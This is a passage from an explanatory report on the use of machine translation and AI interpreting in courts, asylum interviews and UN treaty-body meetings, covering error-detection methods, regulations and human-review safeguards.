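In 132 of the 150 passages where the panel found major errors, only one model's translation contained one. This suggests that comparing models could expose many errors, although Metzger and colleagues did not have the panel judge the less unusual translations of the same passages. A later study by Metzger alone tested the idea without using human translations to find the errors. Checking the 20% of translations that differed most from two other models' versions would catch an estimated 41% of major errors, about twice as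 many as a random check. Adding a measure of the Pali wording's rarity raised this estimate to 61%, but only 9% of the translations checked would contain a major error.

Different models can also fail on the same text. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026), experts examined translations of the Greek physician Galen by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All three models failed badly on the same two passages, which were full of rare pharmacological terms. In Ding's interview test, four of the five systems mistook "march" for the month, so a majority vote would have confirmed the mistake.

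Rare words could at least serve as a warning before anyone translates the text. In the Galen study, the rarity of the terms had an almost perfect negative correlation with translation quality (−0.97), though the two very poor translations probably account for much of that. To give the same warning for Mam, software would need enough Mam text to identify which words are rare.

### Checking terms, omissions and inventions

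A glossary check looks for each listed source term and then for its approved equivalent in the translation. It could easily have caught Wordly's replacement of "Hamas" with the United States. But it often rejects correct inflected forms, as happened with the Nheengatu legal terms described earlier. It also checks only that the terms are present, so it would accept "The witness threatened the defendant" even if the original said that the defendant threatened the witness. Carraro and colleagues found that supplying glossary terms could also produce nonsense, including a phrase that literally means "10 days two hands".

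The simplest test for omissions compares the length of a translation with that of its source. It should catch a translation that loses its last few sentences, but it can miss a dropped "not", which hardly changes the length. The test did badly on Pali. Omission was the most common kind of major error in the four-model audit, yet in Metzger's later study, checking the 20% of translations with the most unusual lengths would find only about 26% of major errors.

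Software can detect endless repetition quite reliably, but a single invented sentence looks like any other. In live interpreting, software can also use the original audio. It can look for transcribed words where a speech detector finds no speech, as Zolkepli did, or run the recogniser twice and compare the results, as Koenecke and colleagues did. Neither check requires much knowledge of the language, and both can find errors that can't be seen in the transcript alone.

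### Do the scores measure good interpreting?

Downie and Moorkens (2026), in *What do the metrics mean?*, argue that automatic metrics alone are not a valid measure of interpreting. The metrics measure how closely the output matches the source or a reference translation, without accounting for who is talking to whom and why. Depending on that context, the same addition or omission can be a mistake or a good decision. One study of church interpreters described the connecting words they added as an aid to listeners, while another study counted similar additions as errors.

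They also give little weight to agreement between metrics and human judges. Agreement tends to be higher when researchers give the judges a rigid scoring scheme, which, they argue, only makes people judge more like the software.

The article reviews earlier research and includes no new test, but its argument implies that metrics can give a low score to a conference interpreter who sensibly compresses a repetitive speech, and a high score to a rendition that keeps every fact but turns a warning into friendly advice. Downie and Moorkens would still use metrics to compare systems, or to form a first impression alongside other evidence.

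Compression is less of a problem in court because the codes forbid most of it, so a strict comparison with the source is closer to what the rules require. The missed changes of tone are more serious, because a hesitation or polite form can affect whether a court believes a witness. None of the detection studies above tested whether software detects the loss of such details.

### Why detection is weakest where courts need it most

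The best results for direct checking come from German and other European languages with plenty of data. Pali and Ancient Greek have few expert readers, but scholars have translated much of their literature into English, and the models may have seen those translations in training. Mam has no comparable body of translated literature.

A detector for Mam would have to learn from the same few texts as the translator. If those texts never use a word in the sense a witness intends, the detector has no more evidence of that sense than the translator had. It could even make things worse by flagging correct translations. A detector trained on one variety of Mam might accept "heel" and flag "ankle" when the witness, who spoke another variety, meant her ankle.

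It would also be hard to measure how well such a detector works. The 80% and 5% in the example can only come from testing it on translations whose errors speakers have already marked. Without that test, a judge can't tell whether a flag is probably right, or whether an hour without flags is evidence that the interpreting was faithful. Carraro and colleagues declined to use learned quality measures as their main evidence because nobody had validated them for Nheengatu.

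Validation is possible if speakers take part. *FUSE* (2025), which won a competition for scoring translations into Indigenous languages of the Americas, combines measures of similarity in spelling, sound and meaning, weighted to match human ratings. But it compares each translation with a correct one, which isn't available in a live hearing. Written tests also may not suit every speaker. The Fongbe evaluators recruited by Adjovi and colleagues rated their own speaking at 4.57 out of 5 but their reading at 3.00, so recordings would probably have been a fairer test.

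### What software could still check in Mam or Quechua

Some simple checks need word lists and a few rules instead of thousands of translated sentences. Speakers would have to help write the lists and rules, and all but the last check need a reasonably accurate transcript. The examples come from errors described earlier, except the first, which Oksanen planted.

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
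|---|---|---|
| Numbers | "30" becomes "300" | Deaths that fell "by 70%" become deaths that fell "to 70%" |
| Names | "Dada", a person, becomes "Dad" | A name that is not on the list |
| Negation | "I do not have so much money" becomes "I have so much money" | A "not" that moves to the wrong verb |
| Length | The last sentences of an answer disappear | A missing "I think" |
| Words during silence | The recogniser invents a "yes" | A spoken word that the recogniser mishears |

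Even these rules need some knowledge of the language. Cuzco Quechua normally marks a negative statement twice, with "mana" and the ending "-chu", so software that counted negatives would flag almost every correct English translation of one. Speakers may also switch to Spanish for numbers and dates. In Oksanen's study, a rule that compared numbers and units caught the planted changes but also flagged harmless differences in how the languages write large numbers.

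Rules could also mark places where the machine had to guess. Whenever the Quechua pronoun "pay" becomes "he" or "she" in English, software could flag the choice, and an officer could ask once whether the person was a man or a woman. Software could also flag a Quechua hearsay ending when the English has no "they say" or similar phrase. Such rules would not detect a change from "touched" to "grabbed".

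## How should people oversee machine interpreting?

Flagging a doubtful pronoun helps only if someone has the authority to stop the interview and ask about it. Courts and governments have begun to write rules on who should have that authority and where they may use machine interpreting. Most of these rules are advisory, and they differ on whether human oversight can make machine interpreting good enough for a hearing.

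### What the rules allow

*Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide from the National Center for State Courts, takes the strictest position, that American state courts should never use machine translation in the courtroom, or anywhere else to explain rights and procedures. The guide allows staff to use it outside the courtroom for brief, simple exchanges, such as giving directions, referring someone to legal aid or finding out roughly what a person needs. Even directions can be risky, because someone sent to the wrong courtroom may miss a hearing.

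State courts that receive federal money must also comply with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by national origin and protects people with limited English. In 2011 the Justice Department strongly discouraged unreviewed machine translation, even with a disclaimer. In March 2025, however, President Trump declared English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 that required agencies to make their services accessible to people with limited English. In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance meant to reduce non-essential multilingual services and presented AI translation as a cost-effective way to communicate across languages. An executive order can't repeal Title VI or the constitutional right to a fair hearing, so a conviction that rests on a mistranslation is as open to challenge as before. But courts now face less federal pressure to check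 translations in advance.

Two matching bills in Wisconsin, AB292 and SB295, would go further by letting courts use AI "in lieu of or in addition to a qualified interpreter". An interpreter working alongside the AI could notice its errors, but a court that replaced the interpreter would lose that check. According to the American Translators Association, both bills had stalled in committee by 23 June 2025, but a broader bill was coming.

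CEPEJ does not ban AI from European hearings, but it asks for human oversight and, where necessary, a way to verify or correct the output, with particular caution in spoken exchanges (guideline 14). It also asks courts to document the technical setting and periodically review how they use such systems (guideline 15). In criminal cases, EU countries must follow Directive 2010/64/EU, which gives suspects and defendants the right to interpretation good enough to safeguard the fairness of the proceedings, and a way to complain if it falls short. The directive allows interpreting by video, telephone or internet, but assumes the interpreter is human. It does not mention machines or cover asylum interviews.

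It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act treats machine interpreting as high-risk, which would bring duties such as logging and human oversight. The high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, but "interpret" there does not refer to interpreting between languages. The list also includes AI that helps officials examine asylum applications. Systems that perform only a preparatory task are exempt, and the Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example. Interpreting an asylum interview is much harder to call preparatory, because the official assesses the interpreted testimony itself, so a court could reasonably decide that the duties apply. The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect.

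The professional associations focus on giving people a choice. Hlavac (2025), in *AUSIT Position Statement on the use of machine translation*, wants providers to tell people when they use AI, let them decline it without penalty and let them switch to a human interpreter at any time. Providers should also explain who is liable for errors and how to complain. The SAFE-AI Task Force, which writes guidelines for AI in interpreting, makes similar demands. According to Spulak, it adds that anyone who declines AI should get a human interpreter promptly and that people should be able to refuse to have their data stored.

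These associations represent people whose work is at risk, and the companies that sell AI interpreting have an interest in its spread. A warning from Isaac Caswell, an engineer at Google Translate, is more persuasive because it runs against his own interest. He said that nobody should use AI translation unchecked in professional, high-stakes situations, because models are good at "very plausible BS", according to BetaKit's *As Google and Cohere expand multilingual AI offerings*. He said this around the time Google added Inuktut in late 2024, so it is better evidence about the software of that time than about today's.

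### Do people catch fluent errors?

Human oversight does little good if the overseer can't see the errors, and the person operating the machine can miss even ridiculous ones. Staff from the National Center for State Courts watched a pilot in which a translation tool repeatedly rendered "court" as various kinds of sports court. Spulak says the public was confused, but court staff didn't understand what was wrong because they couldn't read the output.

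People who know only the target language can judge a translation by little except its fluency. In a 2018 pilot study, Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat found that clumsy sentences badly damaged people's trust in a translation system, while fluent sentences with the wrong meaning damaged it much less. The study was small and used written text, but it suggests that users relied on clumsy wording as a warning sign, which newer systems have largely removed.

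A reviewer who knows both languages can do much better, but the draft suggests a translation before the reviewer has thought of one. Masaru Yamada reported in 2019 that student translators had trouble correcting neural machine translation because its mistakes resembled human ones. Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. For testimony, a reviewer should probably hear each answer in the original before seeing the machine's version. This takes longer, but the reviewer is more likely to notice if the machine writes "grabbed" when the witness said "touched".

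A court could test its reviewers by planting errors in practice recordings. If a reviewer finds 17 of 20, the court knows roughly how much protection the review provides. The tests of error-detecting software showed that planted errors tend to be easier to find than real ones, so the planted errors should include dropped hedges and wrong pronouns as well as altered numbers.

### Review before anyone relies on the text

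The superior court in Orange County, California, uses the Court Application for Translation (CAT), a customised version of Microsoft's Azure translator. The court started with Spanish and Vietnamese, the two languages it needed most. It hired certified translators and interpreters to check quality, tracked errors and put disclaimers on translated documents, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation*. The center lists lower costs and faster translation among the benefits, but gives no figures for savings or errors.

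CAT translates information and documents, so a reviewer can correct the Vietnamese before a litigant reads it. Live interpreting doesn't allow this unless everyone waits. The court also trained the system on its own terminology, which should help with words like "court" but not much with the unpredictable things witnesses say.

Canada's federal government has tried machine translation on a far larger scale. Its Translation Bureau developed GCtranslate, which translates between English and French. The tool launched in one department in June 2025, where about 800 people a day used it to translate an average of one million words (Public Services and Procurement Canada, *GCTranslate presentation*). It reached the whole government a year later (Government of Canada, *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service*, 2026).

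The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, issued in May 2026, makes the tool the default for routine internal translation. A professional must review high-impact text, such as text for ministers or the public. For other text, the notice only strongly recommends a review. The volume of text explains much of this. If a professional can check 5,000 words a day, the one million words that a single department produced would occupy 200 people. *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (Reevely and Hemmadi, 2025) reports that the federal government employed about 1,300 translators in May 2025.

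More than 90% of GCtranslate's first users were satisfied with it, but in November 2026 MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported a large number of errors in the tool's first six months. Both can be true, since a tool that makes one serious error in every 10,000 words and translates a million words a day would make 100 serious errors a day, and more than 12,000 in six months of working days. An error count means little without the number of words checked and the severity of each error. A satisfaction rate can't replace this information, because satisfied users may have missed the errors.

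Canada's case is also close to ideal for human oversight. An enormous amount of text is available in both English and French, many public servants read both languages, and the source text stays on the screen. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) says staff can ask a translator to revise a text, usually within one business day. A court can't wait that long for a witness's answer to be interpreted.

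### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by stakes | A clerk about to explain a deadline through an app | A simple exchange that turns serious halfway through |
| Telling the parties | An odd answer that a lawyer would otherwise blame on the witness | An answer that sounds normal |
| Recording speech and rendition | "Touched" rendered as "grabbed", once somebody compares them | Anything that nobody goes back to check |
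| A listening interpreter | A dropped "I think", within seconds | Errors that a tired interpreter also misses |
| Correction on the record | A wrong word in an answer | The impression it has already made on a jury |
| A later challenge | A mistranslated statement behind a refusal | Errors that the person never learns about |

Stakes depend on the person and the language as well as the subject. Illinois Courts' *VRI BenchCard* (2025), a guide for judges on interpreting by video, generally calls for an interpreter in the room in situations such as competency hearings, contested domestic violence cases and hearings involving people with hearing or cognitive impairments. If a hearing is too delicate for a qualified human interpreter on a screen, it is surely too delicate for an unsupervised machine. Spulak cites a 2021 study in which Google Translate's accuracy on emergency-department instructions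 ranged from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian. A rule that permits "simple conversations" in every language would treat those two as equally safe.

People can easily do a poor job of telling the parties that a machine is interpreting and may make mistakes. A notice on a screen doesn't help someone who can't read it, and a machine should not translate the warning about its own mistakes. Consent also requires an acceptable alternative. If a detained applicant can refuse the machine only by spending another month in detention, her agreement is very weak evidence that she trusts it.

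A recording has to include both the original speech and the rendition, as CEPEJ points out in its fifth guideline. If a synthetic voice talks over a witness, a single microphone may capture neither clearly, so each should have its own track. The court should also save any on-screen text, including wording that the system later replaced, along with the software's name, version and settings. A company may update its model between the hearing and the appeal, and the new version's output from the old audio would not be evidence of what the judge heard.

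Recordings also make random checks possible, and Spulak wants courts to store inputs and outputs partly for this purpose. A clean sample proves less than it seems to. With about 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of segments checked without finding an error

If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen segments and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an asylum file with 200 details would contain two errors on average. The court would also need a separate sample for each language, because 300 correct segments in Spanish would not show how accurate the system is in Punjabi.

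### An interpreter who can stop the exchange

According to Hlavac, an interpreter can supervise a machine by intervening while it interprets or by correcting it later, either at a suitable break or afterwards. Correcting it later is less disruptive, but by then a lawyer may have asked five more questions based on a misinterpreted answer.

American courts already have a similar role. In hearings with deaf and hard-of-hearing people, a counsel-table interpreter checks the court's interpreters and helps the lawyer object, according to Illinois Courts' *DDBHH Bench Card*. She has good reason to look for errors, since the client's case may depend on them. But she works for one side and may see no need to mention an error that helps it. A court that lets a machine interpret would therefore need its own monitor.

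The monitor also needs to know when to step in. Stopping for every awkward phrase would make the hearing impossible to follow. She should stop the hearing at once if the machine changes who did something, whether it happened, a name, a number, a date or how sure the speaker was. She can note smaller differences for the next break, as long as the court deals with them. In consecutive interpreting, she could read each rendition on a screen and release it to the synthetic voice only if it was right. This would prevent listeners from hearing many errors, but it would add a few seconds to each answer.

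A strong objection to having a qualified interpreter monitor the machine is that she has to follow every word anyway, so she could simply interpret. The court saves nothing on her fee, and monitoring two streams of speech is tiring. It makes more sense for the human to interpret while the machine displays a transcript, names and numbers, which is another of Hlavac's options. People tend to drop list items and machines tend to distort meaning, so an interpreter who can see the machine's list as she speaks could combine their strengths. The danger is that an interpreter under pressure starts to read the screen aloud, as some people hired for conferences have done.

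### Correcting a question and correcting an answer

A mistake in interpreting an answer is fairly easy to correct. The monitor states the mistake and gives the correct version, and both stay on the record. A mistake in interpreting a question is worse, because the person answered a different question. If a driver agreed to "Can I find the car?", changing the record to "Can I search the car?" would falsely show that he consented to a search. The court has to strike the answer and ask the question again.

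Someone sometimes has to fill a gap in the record even when every word is translated correctly. CEPEJ gives the example of a witness who points at a photograph and says, "It happened right there." The judge asks her to describe the location, and she says it was at the entrance to the parking area. A system that works only from sound would translate "right there" correctly, but the record would not show where she pointed.

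Spulak advises courts to create a grievance procedure that explains who decides, what evidence counts and what redress is possible, without limiting anyone's right to sue or appeal. Illinois litigants can already file a grievance over inaccurate interpretation, according to Illinois Legal Aid Online. But people complain only about errors they know of, so a lack of complaints is very weak evidence of accuracy. Applicants should receive the recording automatically, early enough for someone who knows the language to listen to it before the appeal deadline.

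The Kansas and Kentucky cases differ on who bears the risk when no recording exists. The Kansas court counted the lack of a Spanish record against the prosecution, whereas in Kentucky the driver could not prove a mistranslation. The Kansas approach seems fairer where an authority chose the machine, since only the authority could have saved the output. The American Translators Association warns that AI companies will have disclaimed liability, which is another reason to put the risk on the institution that chooses to use their products.

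### The case for wider use

A strict rule may not stop people from using machines. Canadian public servants turned to free online translators because official translation could take days or weeks, according to the Canada School of Public Service, and some may have exposed protected information. Demand for federal translators fell by 17% in 2023–24, as Reevely and Hemmadi report. An official tool at least keeps the data inside the government and can keep a log. The same argument applies to police officers, who will probably use their phones to interpret in the middle of the night even if the rules forbid it.

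Human interpreting is also a lower standard than the rules imply. Most hearings have no second interpreter to catch errors like the 200 in the Australian trial. Courts that require recordings, audits and complaint procedures for machines should require them for human interpreters too. Some courts might then find that a supervised machine interprets better than the bilingual acquaintance they normally use.

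Much of the guidance also rests on old tests. The accuracy figures in Spulak's guide come from 2021, and the American Translators Association relies on the WHO's older test of Wordly. Any ban based on quality should have a review date. Canada's notice, for example, requires the government to reassess it within two years.

BetaKit describes research by a Google DeepMind scientist in which more powerful AI models made translators more productive, especially the less skilled ones. That could help with the shortage of people who translate court forms, but the research doesn't show that an interpreter could handle twice as many witnesses.

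The best reply is that oversight costs money and institutions cutting costs will drop it first. *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (Morrison, 2026) reports that Canada's Translation Bureau plans to shed 339 employees through retirements and resignations between 2025 and 2030. The union opposes the plan. Fewer translators may still be enough if machines take over the routine work, but the government's rule is that difficult texts go to professionals, and more machine translation means more text that someone should check. California's courts used their app for years without reviewing any conversations in Punjabi.

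A machine that misreads "mi jefe" can also repeat the mistake in every office that uses it, whereas a bad human interpreter affects only the cases she works on. A correction can likewise benefit every office, provided that somebody finds the error and the company fixes it. Wider use is easiest to defend for documents like Orange County's, because a professional can correct them before anyone relies on them, which isn't possible with live testimony.

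### At a clerk's counter

Suppose a man who speaks Punjabi comes to a courthouse counter with a letter. The clerk gives him a professionally translated card, with a recorded version, explaining that the machine makes mistakes and that he can ask for an interpreter. The clerk can use the machine to tell him where the lift is, but should call a telephone interpreter if he mentions a date, money, a criminal charge or fear of another person. Illinois Courts list remote interpreting as an option for this kind of conversation, along with bilingual staff and a companion who speaks English.

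The subject of the conversation has to trigger the call to an interpreter, because the clerk can't judge the quality of the translation. "I have so much money" sounds fine, but because it mentions money, the clerk would call an interpreter, who would hear that the speaker does not have much. The rule would also have helped the man whose "DUI" became an "IUD", because he was asking about a conviction, but only if the clerk could still tell that from the translation. Any answer that makes no sense should therefore also trigger a call, and the clerk should not be allowed to tell the man that he doesn't make sense.

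The court saves the audio and text, and a Punjabi speaker checks a random sample every month. If the reviewer finds a serious error, the court should contact the person affected while there is still time to act, because improving the software later won't help that person.

### At a treaty-body meeting

A treaty body is a UN committee of independent experts that checks whether states comply with a human rights treaty. Its members question a government's delegation in public and later agree on their conclusions in private. A government may argue for a week before deciding that its delegate will say the police "regret" a death, not that they "apologise" for it. If the machine renders "regret" as "apologise", the committee may record an admission that the state never made.

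Human interpreters should therefore handle the questioning. A machine could provide captions for people who follow online in a language without an interpreter, with a notice that the captions are unofficial. Delegations usually read their opening statements from a text, so they could submit it in advance with their preferred place names, and somebody could check those captions beforehand. Replies to questions are harder because nobody can check them in advance.

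Asking the speaker to clarify, as a court might, would not always work in diplomacy, because delegates may be vague on purpose. A colleague in the booth can correct the rendition instead. Participants can already correct the UN's summary records, so delegations can challenge the wording later. The organisers should keep recordings of the original speech and every language channel, so that such disputes don't depend on memory.

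The private session needs more care. Committee members could reasonably use a quick machine translation of a colleague's draft to follow the discussion. But they should not adopt a sentence until a human translator has compared the language versions, and the software must not send a confidential draft to an outside company.

### In a K'iche' asylum interview

The asylum interview is the hardest of the three cases because the safeguards depend on an interpreter who can listen and stop the exchange, and no K'iche' interpreter is available. A mistranslation will therefore go uncorrected until later. The officer can still find out which town the applicant comes from, play her a spoken notice in her variety of K'iche' and record her on a separate microphone. If the officer also lets her finish her story before asking questions, there will be fewer machine-translated questions for her to misunderstand.

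The machine's English should go into the file as the officer's working notes, clearly labeled, never as the K'iche' speaker's statement. If she later says "my father" where the notes have "my boss", the officer should not treat the difference as a contradiction until a K'iche' interpreter has compared both with the recording.

The safeguard proposed earlier, that a machine rendition may let an applicant proceed but never justify a refusal, doesn't necessarily save the scarce interpreter's time. Reviewing a recording means listening to the original, comparing the rendition and writing corrections, which can easily take longer than the interview did. Machine interpreting followed by review saves interpreter hours only if:

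share of interviews that need review < hours to interpret live ÷ hours to review

If an interview takes two hours and its review takes five, the arrangement saves the interpreter time only when fewer than 40% of interviews need a review. A good system might achieve that, but with a poor one, officers would be unsure about most applicants, and the interpreter would spend more time correcting the machine's work than she would have spent interpreting. The office would do better to record the woman's account in K'iche' without machine interpreting, send it to an interpreter overnight and save its questions until that interpreter can join by telephone.
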